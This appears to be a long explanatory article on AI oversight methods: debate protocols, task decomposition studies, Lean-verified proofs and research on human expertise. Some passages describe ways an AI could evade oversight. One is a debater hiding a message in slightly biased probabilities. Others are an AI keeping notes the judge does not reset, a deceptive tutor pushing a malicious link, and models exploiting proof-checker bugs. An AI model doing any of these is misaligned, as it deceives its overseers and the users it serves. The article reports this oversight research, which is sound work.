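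Suppose Alice's claim rests on ten smaller ones, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob says that one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick one that is true, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she then splits that claim into ten smaller ones in the same way, he can be off by about one point. Her reward depends on the size of his error, so she gains very little from an argument whose flaw she can't locate.

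Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can hold a dishonest Alice to a small reward on average, using somewhat more computing power than she does. An honest Alice is sure of winning on average only under two further assumptions: she can answer every smaller claim in her argument correctly, and the argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts cause only a small doubt about the conclusion.

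The number ρ (rho) measures stability. If each part of an argument has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ% chance of being wrong. If a claim holds when most of the published studies support it, and two thirds of them do, then ρ is 4. A chain of 50 steps that must all hold has a ρ of 50, because the 1% doubts can add up to 50%. The method therefore suits conclusions that rest on a lot of overlapping evidence much better than it suits long deductions, which are the usual example of an argument that a judge can't follow. Proof-checking software handles long deductions by checking every step.

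The protocol rejects unstable arguments, even correct ones. That is the safer mistake for someone worried about false positives, but it means some true answers can't win.

Going from five parts per step to ten also multiplies Bob's computing by more than 30,000. With a ρ of 4 and ten levels of argument, the reward that the theorem guarantees an honest Alice is about a four-millionth of the largest possible reward in the last round. An incentive that small would be hard to detect in training. An earlier version of the theorem had an error in its definition of stability. Three researchers found and corrected it, then joined as authors.

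*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Bob can either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive, in which case she loses, or choose one of its parts to debate further. He doesn't have to know where the flaw is, because he can choose at random.

If Alice says that two thirds of the papers support her claim when no more than half do, at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support must be false. Bob would catch her at least one time in four by checking one paper chosen at random from those she counts. If she relies on 50 papers out of 99, one false paper could overturn the result, so Bob would have to check all 50. In that case, he may object to the argument's form without identifying a mistake.

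The reduction in checking grows with each level. If every claim depends on 99 others, there are 970,299 claims to check three levels down. With a ρ of 4 at each level, a single run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie, so 300 runs would all miss it less than 1% of the time.

Li and colleagues' guarantee holds for every question, whereas prover-estimator debate is reliable only on average over many questions. In their protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training more stable. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better while it treats human judgement as an oracle. To handle more sensitive arguments, researchers would need to use some knowledge of how human judgements are connected, such as which mistakes tend to occur together.

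### Doing without an honest opponent

Debate assumes that at least one debater argues for the truth. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that a single advocate is enough if the conclusion would still hold when a small share of the oracle's answers are wrong.

Alice lists all the oracle's answers and proves that her conclusion follows from them. Suppose the true conclusion would be the same even if 1% of the answers were wrong. If Alice's conclusion is false, more than 1% of the answers on her list must be false, and a judge who checks 300 at random will find a false one about 95% of the time. But if the conclusion depends on every answer, Alice needs only one lie, and the judge may have to check them all unless a second debater can find the false answer and point to it.

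Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, made this more efficient by letting the judge rewind the AI, which a judge can't do to a person. The judge saves the AI's state, asks a question, then restores the saved state and asks another. The AI can't fit its second answer to its first because it has no memory of the first. The guarantee fails if the AI can keep notes somewhere that the judge doesn't reset.

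Tests of the protocol used the judge from the 2018 pixel experiment, a digit classifier, as the oracle. In the largest test, running the whole computation would have taken about 67 million queries to the oracle, while the protocol typically needed about 76. The protocol verifies only what the classifier would output, and the classifier often misidentifies digits when given only six pixels. Even a perfect check of a computation based on its outputs would therefore confirm those mistakes.

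### Judges who make mistakes

Zhang and colleagues model the judge as a person who carries out the checks and can make mistakes. The judge questions one AI and accepts its claim only if it passes enough checks. More checks catch more false claims but also lead the judge to reject more true ones, as more steps do in a long argument.

Suppose an organiser is checking a large conference schedule. In a bad schedule, one requirement in 20 is broken. She checks requirements at random, always notices a broken one, and wrongly fails a sound one 2% of the time. To reduce her chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5%, she needs 42 checks. A perfect schedule then has only a 43% chance of passing all of them. Smaller and easier checks would help if they reduced her error rate enough. Zhang and colleagues make the error rate depend on her effort, expertise and fatigue, so missing knowledge enters their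 model as a higher error rate on each check.

A debater may be able to influence the judge on a separate question even when the verdict is correct. In doubly-efficient debate with a noisy oracle, the judge has to tolerate small errors in the probabilities that one debater, Alice, reports. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that she can use this tolerance to send a message by reporting figures slightly too high or too low. The verdict stays the same, but the transcript can carry information about the separate question. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Checking for errors that lean the same way over many rounds reduces this leak but does not eliminate it.

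Nearly all these models also assume that the debaters already know how the judge will decide. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Its debaters have to learn from a series of verdicts and never see the true answers. For some problems, opposing debaters never learn to answer correctly, while cooperating debaters learn to do so after a fixed number of mistakes.

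Wrong verdicts do more damage in learning from debate than false answers do in ordinary learning. In ordinary learning, the learner is shown the answers, and if a few are false, it makes roughly one extra mistake for each. In learning from debate, each wrong verdict can cause several mistakes. On some problems, a learner would make ten mistakes with a perfect judge but on the order of a thousand with a judge that was wrong 100 times.

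Lechner and colleagues also question the theory's account of why an AI is superior to its judge. They doubt that any physical machine will solve the hardest cases of NP problems, let alone PSPACE ones. When an AI seems to solve such cases, as AlphaFold does in predicting the shapes of proteins, they think it has probably learned regularities in the cases that nature produces. On this view, the AI's main advantage is knowledge that people don't have. The argument is weaker against doubly-efficient debate, which doesn't require an AI to solve such hard problems. An AI that can carry out a billion simple steps has a large computational advantage over a person even if every problem it solves is in P. But if Lechner and colleagues are right about the AI's main advantage, the oracle has to supply the knowledge that the human judge is most likely to lack.

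## Splitting a long judgement into short checks

Debate protocols break a long argument into pieces so that the judge only has to check the one in dispute. Decomposition also splits the argument, but without a dispute. Judges check the pieces, or a sample of them, and a person or program combines the results. Decomposition works if a judge can assess each piece on its own and correct pieces add up to a correct whole.

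### Summarising a book that no judge has read

An early large test used novels. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3 to summarise books that averaged more than 100,000 words, although the model could take in only about 1,500 words at a time. Ordinary training would have required people to read a whole book before they could judge a single summary of it. The team avoided this as follows:

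1. A program cuts the book into passages.
2. The model summarises each passage in roughly a fifth to a tenth of its length. It also sees summaries of earlier passages, so it has some idea of the story so far.
3. The program joins a group of these summaries together, typically ten or more, and the model summarises the result.
4. The third step repeats until one summary covers the whole book.

Hired raters wrote example summaries or chose the better of two model-written ones, and the model learned from both. They judged each summary only against the text it directly summarized, which was either a passage or a set of shorter summaries.

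If a 100,000-word book is split into 100 passages and each summary is a tenth as long as its source, there are 100 summaries of passages, ten summaries of those summaries, and one final summary. Judging each of these 111 summaries means reading about 1,000 words, so checking them all would take more reading than the book itself. The saving comes from dividing the checks among raters and doing only a sample of them. Wu and colleagues estimate that each judgement would have cost over 50 times as much if raters had needed to read the whole book.

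For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, but on average its summaries were significantly worse than those written by people. They also scored lower than the model's work on any single stage, because errors from each stage carried over into the next. A rater could approve most of the pieces and still get a poor summary of the book.

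Splitting the task caused some of the errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes it clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. A rater who saw only the same passage would have little reason to object. Splitting the task meant the rater didn't need time to read the whole book, but it also removed the knowledge needed to catch this error. To catch it, the rater would need a sentence from elsewhere in the chapter rather than more time with the passage.

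A person who doubts the marriage proposal can trace it back through the summaries to the original passage. This works for isolated facts, but not for a theme such as slowly growing resentment. Each sign of resentment may be too minor to include in a chapter summary, so the theme can disappear even if every summary is reasonable. Clues in a mystery novel are also hard to keep, since someone summarising the second chapter doesn't know which details will matter in the last. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model could learn better ways to divide a book, but they doubt that this would solve the problem of scattered details.

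### Giving people the difficult parts

More recent studies split up questions instead of texts. The AI divides a question into subtasks, answers those it is confident about and leaves the rest to a person. Rishub Jain, first author of the Google DeepMind fact-checking study, led two such projects in 2026.

For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,886 questions on facts, science, logic, long stories and deceptive AI assistants. They first sent questions to unaided people when GPT-5-mini seemed unsure. This raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a gain too small for a study of this size to distinguish from chance.

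They then tested subtasks on the 191 questions where the model's confidence was lowest. GPT-5-mini divided each question into about nine subtasks and proposed an answer to each subtask. People had to answer the subtasks on which GPT-5-mini's confidence was below 0.8, about a fifth of the total, and could overrule its answers to the rest. GPT-5-mini then combined the answers into a final one for each question.

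The table shows how many of the 122 test questions each method got right. The human verdict is the majority of three people's answers.

| Type of question | Questions | People alone | People with subtasks | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts found by searching | 20 | 9 | 11 | 6 |
| Long stories | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Puzzles and other reasoning tasks | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate science | 12 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
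| Very hard expert questions | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Deceptive AI assistants | 17 | 9 | 0 | 14 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 36 | 46 |

Xu and colleagues' own figures show that humans answered fewer of these questions correctly with delegation (36, down from 43), although the researchers describe it as improving accuracy. The deception questions account for the whole drop; without them, the score would have risen slightly, from 34 to 36. The numbers in most rows are too small to support firm conclusions, but the researchers also read the subtasks, which show why the method failed.

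In one deception question, an AI tutor chats about gardening while trying to get the user to click on a malicious link. People had to decide whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. GPT-5-mini produced ten subtasks on topics such as weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away. None concerned the tutor's behaviour, so even perfect answers could not have settled the question.

Something similar happened with logic puzzles. GPT-5-mini translated each character's statement into formal logic with full confidence, but sometimes left out the step of working out which statements could be true together. In those cases, the model still had to do this hard part when it combined the answers, so splitting the puzzle did not overcome the limit on its reasoning.

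Subtasks suited questions that already consisted of separate searches. If a question asks for a politician who took up a post in the same year as two other events, a person can look up each event and then the politician. The gain on long stories is less impressive than it looks, because people were probably passing on the AI's answers. They answered only 0.5% of those subtasks, and the result matched the AI's score exactly. People's unaided score on the science questions may be too high, because the correct answer was always the first option, which they chose unusually often.

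### Reviewing answers instead of giving them

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) describes the second project, which was larger and closer to real oversight. In it, 416 people judged 3,957 items. They decided, for example, whether a household robot should carry out a task, whether an AI's message was deceptive, and which of two replies a user had preferred.

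Gemini 3 Flash wrote the subtasks and answered each one several times, and its confidence was the share of attempts that agreed. It filled in the high-confidence answers, which people could edit, and left the others blank. It then either split the remaining subtasks further or combined the answers for the person to review. Three people judged each item, and their most common answer was the final judgement.

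| Items | People alone (%) | People with subtasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62.5 | 64.5 |
| Gemini right when working alone | About 78 (implied) | About 89 (implied) |
| Gemini wrong when working alone | 36.2 | 21.8 |

Overall accuracy rose by two points with subtasks, but people corrected far fewer of Gemini's errors. Gemini alone got about 1,440 items wrong. Unaided people got about 520 of these right, compared with about 315 for people with subtasks. People with subtasks made up for this with about 290 more correct answers on items that Gemini had also got right. Those extra answers are of little use to an overseer, who could have had them by accepting Gemini's verdict. People with subtasks also approved more of the unsafe robot plans, correctly rejecting 84.9% of them, compared with 89.7% for unaided people.

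Delegation is supposed to direct people's effort to the subtasks the AI can't do, but Gemini left few for them. On questions about cultural knowledge, the largest set, it filled in 96% of the subtasks, and 86.5% of sessions had no blanks. People were therefore mostly reviewing the model's answers, much like the fact-checkers who read an AI's explanation and accepted its mistakes.

One item shows how the subtasks could steer people. Raters had to pick the better of two replies to a user who worried that writing for streaming audiences had changed the art. Gemini asked which reply validated the user's concern more fully, then repeated the original question of which was better overall as another subtask. It filled in the second reply as the answer to both. All three people who saw the subtasks chose the second reply, while all three unaided people chose the first, which the user preferred. This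 item is not typical, because Shi and colleagues picked it from those where assistance had the largest effect.

Xu and colleagues found no such loss on items the AI got wrong, where individual accuracy was 19.3% without subtasks and 20.5% with them. With Xu and colleagues' model, people did more of the work themselves, which may have helped, but the questions were also so hard that accuracy without subtasks was already low and had little room to fall.

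#### When the helper lacks the facts

Shi and colleagues gave the assisting models no search tool for factual questions that called for a web search. Unassisted people answered 80.4% of the test questions correctly, compared with 76.7% for those given subtasks. This is weak evidence of harm, because the difference is nine questions out of 240 and individuals scored about 71% either way.

With another form of help, accuracy on the factual questions fell much more, by 26.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, also without search, listed up to three possible answers with reasons, and people chose one or gave their own. Seeing plausible names from the model's memory may have discouraged people from looking for the right one, whereas the subtasks left some blanks that people had to fill in. But the two methods also used different models, so it's unclear from the study which difference mattered.

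Even subtasks could mislead people. One question asked for a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after a certain singer and 60 years after a certain producer. Gemini reached the correct final answer but didn't show it. Three people each started from a different fact that Gemini had filled in, and each arrived at a different wrong director. Gemini had split the question before it had determined which facts belonged in the chain of reasoning.

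By contrast, both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when it is appropriate to treat groups differently. These questions were based on legislation and medical sources, and the simplest explanation is that the models' help drew on rules that the raters didn't know. On the test questions, people with subtasks scored 72.4%, the same as Gemini alone.

Shi and colleagues warn that none of these differences are causal estimates, because they recruited people for each condition in separate studies and cannot show from their records that assignment was random. On the robot tasks, all the unaided verdicts came from only 11 people, compared with 43 for the subtasks, so a few unusually careful people could account for part of the gap. The fall on items that Gemini got wrong is large and fits earlier experiments on over-reliance, but its exact size is uncertain.

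### A proof that a computer checks step by step

In mathematics, many short checks can together settle a long judgement. The mathematician Levent Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, an AI model made by his employer, Anthropic, and released it on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the hypothesis is that all the function's zeros (the inputs for which it equals 0) lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones. Alpöge published a four-page note but no conventional paper. The proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean.

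Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs so precisely that a computer can check them. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says his main reason for using it is its library, Mathlib, which already contains a large body of verified mathematics. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This usually involves so many steps that software has to do the checking.

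A small theorem shows how the checking works. In Mathlib, a whole number is even if it equals *r* + *r* for some whole number *r*. To prove that the sum of two even numbers, *m* and *n*, is even:

1. Because *m* and *n* are even, the proof can write *m* = *a* + *a* and *n* = *b* + *b*.
2. It offers *a* + *b* as the number that, added to itself, gives *m* + *n*.
3. It must now show that (*a* + *a*) + (*b* + *b*) = (*a* + *b*) + (*a* + *b*).
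4. It cites a theorem from the library: for any four numbers, (*w* + *x*) + (*y* + *z*) = (*w* + *y*) + (*x* + *z*).
5. Lean puts *a*, *a*, *b* and *b* in the four places and confirms that the result is exactly the equation in step 3.

Lean would reject the proof if the equation didn't match or if the proof hadn't met a condition of the cited theorem. A small program called the kernel does this checking without tracking the overall argument, and Lean accepts nothing that the kernel rejects. The kernel has also checked the cited theorem and the theorems it depends on, down to a few axioms.

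Alpöge's proof came in 175,187 files. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof's main theorems depend on 1,484,729 separate definitions and results. A person reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read the code. If they assessed each definition or result correctly 99.9% of the time, they would still make about 1,500 mistakes. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checking program finished checking the full proof in under 28 minutes.

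Each piece of a Lean proof names every definition and theorem it uses, so it keeps its context when separated from the rest, unlike a passage of a novel. The kernel also checks that the pieces together prove the theorem, so the proof can't skip the hard step as GPT-5-mini did with logic puzzles. Because the kernel checks every step, nobody has to locate a flaw, which is the task a debater fails at in the obfuscated-arguments problem.

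On 25 November, a version of about 76,000 lines appeared, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed it too. The shorter version didn't make the theorem any more certain, but it may help people understand the proof, which is a separate and slower task than checking it. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove. By then, mathematicians already had a reliable verdict on the proof, though hardly any of them could have followed it.

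### What people still had to judge

In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the day after its release. They used four criteria from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. The formal statement must be correct, the code must compile, it must prove exactly that statement, and the proof must be valid. Only people could judge whether the formal statement was correct, but computers did most of the checking for the other three.

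In Mathlib, the Riemann hypothesis is the statement that for every complex number *s* other than 1, if the zeta function is 0 at *s* and *s* is not a negative even number, then the real part of *s* is ½. The negative even numbers are excluded because they are the trivial zeros. The number 1 is excluded because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns a value at that point. A number theorist can compare this short statement with a textbook in a few minutes.

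Someone who has never studied the zeta function can reread the sentence for a month without learning whether those exceptions are standard or a way of avoiding counterexamples, but one remark from an expert would settle it. This is a knowledge gap by the test for telling the two causes of failure apart, and almost no reasoning limit remains.

The reader must also trust the definition of the zeta function, which is more technical. Mathlib includes proofs of familiar facts that make this easier, such as that the function equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … wherever that sum converges. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) also described the statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Alpöge's argument.

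Alpöge also proved a generalised version of the hypothesis for a family of related functions, and the release included its own formal statements of that result. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause. In two of them, a "greater than" sign excludes zeros that the hypothesis is not about. Changing it to "greater than or equal to" would make the statements false and so impossible to prove. A clause that excluded too much would be more dangerous, because the theorem would be true but weaker than the one mathematicians wanted, and every checking program would accept it.

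A formal theorem sometimes differs from the intended one. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Xena found that for about 38 of 290 theorems that came with code, the code didn't state the paper's main result. For one paper on a conjecture that had been open since 1960, the code proved only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but anyone who took "comes with Lean code" to mean "verified" would have approved a result that nobody had checked.

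To rule this out for the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Rubinstein and Sutherland also checked which axioms the proof used, because a Lean author can add assumptions, including the statement to be proved. Both found only Lean's three standard axioms.

The checker itself can also be wrong. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding bugs, and that people found several in Lean's kernel and other checkers that year. Some worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, although Breitner had not seen one do so unprompted. Running the same kernel again would only repeat the mistake. The communities around these checkers therefore used several checkers written by different people in different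 programming languages, which are unlikely to share a bug. Two of them, including Breitner's con-leche, come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound.

### Which judgements can be split this way

Few judgements are as easy to divide as a formal proof:

| Judgement | Can a judge check each piece alone? | Do correct pieces make the whole correct? |
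|---|---|---|
| A proof in Lean | Yes | Yes |
| A drug dose calculated from a formula | Yes | Yes, if the formula fits the patient |
| A question made of linked facts | Usually, with a search engine | Yes, if the links are right |
| A factual report | Mostly | No, because it may omit something important |
| A summary of a novel | Only partly | No |
| Whether an AI assistant is deceptive | Often not | No |

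Claim-by-claim fact-checking suits factual reports and can catch false sentences, but a report can mislead even when every sentence is true. Deception is even harder to judge in parts, because an action such as sending a link may be harmless or suspicious depending on the rest of the conversation. Better subtasks could at least keep the judge focused on the right question. Xu and colleagues suggest asking, for each part of a conversation, whether the assistant's behaviour fits its stated goal.

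Outside mathematics, the most promising candidates are programs whose purpose someone can state exactly, but the statement is easy to get wrong. Suppose a company wants proof that a program sorts a list of payments by size, but specifies only that each payment in the output must be at least as large as the one before. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, so the company also has to specify that the output contains the same payments as the input. A computer can check that the program meets the specification, even though this may take millions of steps, but noticing the missing requirement takes someone who knows what the company wants.

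The two digoxin cases differ in the same way. A program could verify every line of the kidney calculation and catch the doubled dose. But it would also approve an error-free calculation for the woman taking amiodarone if the premises left out that drug or the rule for adjusting the dose. A pharmacist could leave the arithmetic to the program but would still have to read the premises.

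## Graduate science questions and expertise as stored reasoning

A knowledge gap can be a missing fact, source or expertise, but expertise doesn't fit well with the other two. A judge can look up a drug interaction in a minute but might need ten years to learn chemistry, and much of what a chemist learns in those years is how to get from some facts to others. If expertise is largely reasoning that someone did earlier and stored, a judge without it seems to have both a knowledge gap and a reasoning limit. The two causes are then harder to separate than they appear to be in the digoxin cases.

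### Clever people with a search engine

GPQA, which later supplied questions for AI debates, shows what happens when able people can search for facts but have no training in the subject. Rein and colleagues (2023) paid specialists in biology, physics and chemistry, who had PhDs or were studying for them, to write multiple-choice questions in their own fields. They wanted the questions to be "Google-proof", so that searching the web would not be enough to answer them. Each question went through these stages:

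1. A specialist wrote the question, with four options.
2. A second specialist in the same field answered it and commented on it, and the writer could then revise it.
3. A third specialist answered the resulting version.
4. Three non-experts answered it, using the web.

The non-experts held PhDs in sciences other than the subject of the question, according to *USA* (2026), a paper on training AI agents that uses GPQA as a test. They spent more than half an hour on each question on average, and Rein and colleagues offered them large bonuses for correct answers.

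The last column below assumes that people guessed at random whenever they didn't know the answer.

| Who answered | Correct (%) | Answers they knew (%, estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts with the web | 34 | 12 |
| Experts in the field | 65 | 53 |
| Experts, discounting mistakes they later recognised | 74 | 65 |

Experts disagreed with the question's writer 35% of the time. In about a quarter of those cases, they later explained their mistake. Counting these cases as agreement raises the agreement rate from 65% to 74%. These figures cover all 546 questions. Most AI developers use a subset called GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions that experts agreed on and non-experts tended to get wrong. Human scores on that subset would partly reflect how Rein and colleagues chose the questions.

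The non-experts probably scored 34% because they lacked something more specific to the field than general reasoning ability and harder to look up than a simple fact. They had trained as scientists, so they could reason. They could also find facts, and they had time to read several pages on each question.

The argument has some gaps. Nobody established that every necessary fact was on the open web. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) notes that GPQA's wrong options were designed to attract non-experts, so the 34% doesn't show how a chemist would do on ordinary physics questions. A search engine is also a poor substitute for the test that tells the two causes apart, because that test supplies the missing fact, while a search engine leaves the non-expert to work out which of millions of facts is missing.

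Writers disagree about what GPQA measures. From the New World's *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark* argues that it tests narrow expertise, while *USA* says it requires both expertise and multi-step reasoning. Today's best models do well on it. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 95.45%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 95.20% and Grok 4.6 at 94.70%, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls the benchmark "clearly saturated".

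### What a chess master sees

Psychologists studying chess had an explanation for this kind of expertise decades before GPQA. Chess is well suited to studying it because the whole position is visible, so a novice and a master start with the same facts.

In the 1940s, Adriaan de Groot found that the best chess players thought of good moves sooner than weaker players did, but didn't consider many more moves. He concluded that the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

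In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) studied what such players see. They showed a master, a good club player and a beginner a chess position for five seconds, then asked them to rebuild it from memory. With middle-game positions of about 25 pieces, the master placed 16 correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the researchers scattered the same pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

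An exceptional memory would have helped with the random boards too. Chase and Simon concluded instead that the master remembers familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks. If short-term memory holds about five items, a player who recalls 20 pieces must be storing them in groups of four or five. The players also put down several pieces in quick succession, then paused for two seconds or more, as if recalling the next group. The master recognised four of nine further positions from published games, but recalled them barely better than the rest (83% against 79%), so he wasn't just remembering whole games.

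Chase and Simon write that practice turns "slow, conscious deductive reasoning" into fast perception. A master who once had to work out that a certain group of pieces defends the king now sees it at once. *Perception in Chess* studied only three players and tested their memory more than their judgement, so it can't establish this by itself. *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions* later supported the claim by finding that players remember a position less well when it is mirrored. Mirroring leaves nearly all the attacks and defences unchanged, so it should hardly affect players who work them out afresh. The drop in recall therefore suggests that players rely on stored patterns, or chunks. The paper estimates that masters know some 50,000 of them.

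The psychologist Dennis Holding objected that chess skill depends more on searching through possible moves than on recognising patterns. *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible* replies that a player needs recognition to search well. On that view, masters still calculate, but recognition gives their search a better starting point.

### How several steps become one

In *Acquisition of Problem-Solving Skill* (1980), the psychologist John Anderson, Greeno and colleagues gave a more detailed account of how reasoning turns into something like knowledge. They followed school students learning to write geometry proofs and built a computer simulation of the process.

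One rule the students learned is that two triangles are congruent, meaning identical in shape and size, if two sides and the angle between them match. A student who has just read this applies it slowly, often reciting or rereading it, and compares one part at a time with the diagram. In the simulation, practice merges steps that regularly follow one another into a single step. The rule also becomes part of that step, so the student no longer has to recall it. To prove two triangles congruent, the student eventually looks for the two sides and the angle straight away. With more practice, a student who already knows that both pairs of sides match goes directly to the angle. Anderson calls this knowledge compilation, after the way a computer program is translated into a faster form.

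The same account explains why giving someone a fact may not help much. A textbook can define supplementary angles in one sentence, as two angles that add up to 180 degrees. Anderson, Greeno and colleagues list six procedures that use this definition, including finding one angle from the other and proving two angles equal because their supplements are equal. A student who can recite the definition may be unable to carry out any of them.

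Anderson (1985), in *Skill Acquisition*, reports an experiment that comes close to isolating the stored step. Students practised working out the results of short expressions in the programming language LISP. Some pairs of functions appeared three times as often as others, but each individual function appeared equally often. Over four days, students averaged 6.55 seconds on the frequent pairs and 8.61 seconds on the rare ones. Since they had practised the individual functions equally, the difference must have come from practice at combining them.

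Merging steps should also make long arguments more reliable, because there are fewer steps to get wrong. If a novice judges each step correctly 98% of the time, they have a 36% chance of getting through a 50-step argument without a mistake. An expert who has learned through practice to merge every five steps into one has only 10 steps to judge. If the merged steps are as reliable as the original ones, the expert's chance is 82%.

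Compiled skills are narrow, which matters when hiring experts as judges. In the LISP experiment, four days of practice at working out results raised accuracy at that task from 58% to 85%. Accuracy at writing expressions to produce a given result rose only from 71% to 74%, although both tasks use the same facts. Anderson, Greeno and colleagues also mention that students who were fairly good at producing proofs made gross errors when checking them. Checking proofs is even closer to a judge's task than the LISP exercises are. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997), in *The Role of Examples and Rules*, cite a later study that found some transfer between the two directions, though people remained much better at the one they had practised. Still, a chemist who designs reactions every day may need practice at finding mistakes in other people's designs.

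### Choosing the right law

Chess and LISP are closed systems with few rules. Physics is more similar to GPQA, and the stored reasoning in physics seems to be about which rule to use.

In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight physics PhD students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a mechanics course to sort 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them. The undergraduates put problems about blocks on slopes in one pile and problems about rotating discs in another. The PhD students grouped problems that looked different but depended on the same law, such as the conservation of energy.

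The two groups had largely noticed the same things. In a related study, novices and graduate students circled the words that helped them decide how difficult a problem was, and the graduate students' words were nearly always among those the novices had circled. But they inferred different things from the words. Experts mentioned features not stated in the text, such as the absence of outside forces or a clear "before" and "after". Chi and colleagues call these second-order features because a reader has to derive them.

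This can matter a lot. One of the problems asks how far a spring compresses at most when a block falls onto it. Suppose the block has a mass of one kilogram and falls 40 centimetres before reaching the spring, gravity pulls it with a force of 10 newtons, and the spring's resistance grows by 100 newtons for each metre of compression.

A novice in the study set the formula for the force of gravity equal to the formula for the force of a spring. With these numbers, that gives 10 = 100*c*, so the compression *c* is 10 centimetres. But the block is still moving downwards when the two forces balance, so it compresses the spring further. An expert thought of the conservation of energy as soon as she read that the block had been dropped from a height. The energy the block loses in falling equals the energy stored in the spring at the lowest point, so 10 × (0.4 + *c*) = ½ × 100 × *c*², which gives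 a compression of 40 centimetres.

Suppose an AI gives the novice's solution and someone has to judge it. Both formulas are standard and the arithmetic is correct, so checking the facts and the calculation would not reveal the mistake. A physicist could correct the judge's verdict by pointing out that the block is still moving when the forces balance. A judge who knows basic mechanics could also work this out, given enough time. Under the test for telling the two causes apart, either the missing fact or more time to reason would be enough, as expected when the judge lacks a fact they could have derived.

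The contrast between experts and novices is less sharp than in this example. In *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre found that superficial similarities mislead experts too, and that novices can sometimes use the underlying principles. In *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, Mason and Singh gave a similar task to three introductory classes and reported findings that contrast with those of Chi and colleagues, whose eight undergraduates were too few to represent all beginners. These criticisms bear more on how sharply the groups differ than on whether practice helps people see which law applies.

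### Knowing the axioms without their consequences

Philosophers have a related puzzle, the problem of logical omniscience. Standard logics of knowledge include a principle that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* writes roughly as follows, where K stands for "the person knows that":

K(*p* → *q*) → (K*p* → K*q*)

The standard models of knowledge assume that anyone who knows *p* and knows that *p* implies *q* also knows *q*. They also assume that people know every logical truth. Together, these assumptions mean that people know everything that follows from what they know. A judge like that would have no reasoning limit and could go wrong only through missing information.

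Nobody knows everything that follows from what they know. The usual axioms of mathematics fit on a page, and mathematicians had known them for about a century before Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. But rejecting the principle entirely would be just as odd, because someone who knows that a patient takes 250 micrograms of a drug surely knows that the patient takes more than 200. People know the close consequences of what they know and miss the distant ones. No obvious line separates the two, because a long derivation is a series of short ones. With practice, people come to simply know consequences they once had to derive.

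Programmers use the same trade-off. A program that needs the sine of an angle can calculate it every time, or calculate the values once, store them in a table and look them up. Someone who sees only the answers can't tell which method the program used. In one theory of skill, which Anderson, Fincham and Douglass attribute to Gordon Logan, people learn in almost exactly this way, starting with a general procedure and then memorising the answers to problems that recur.

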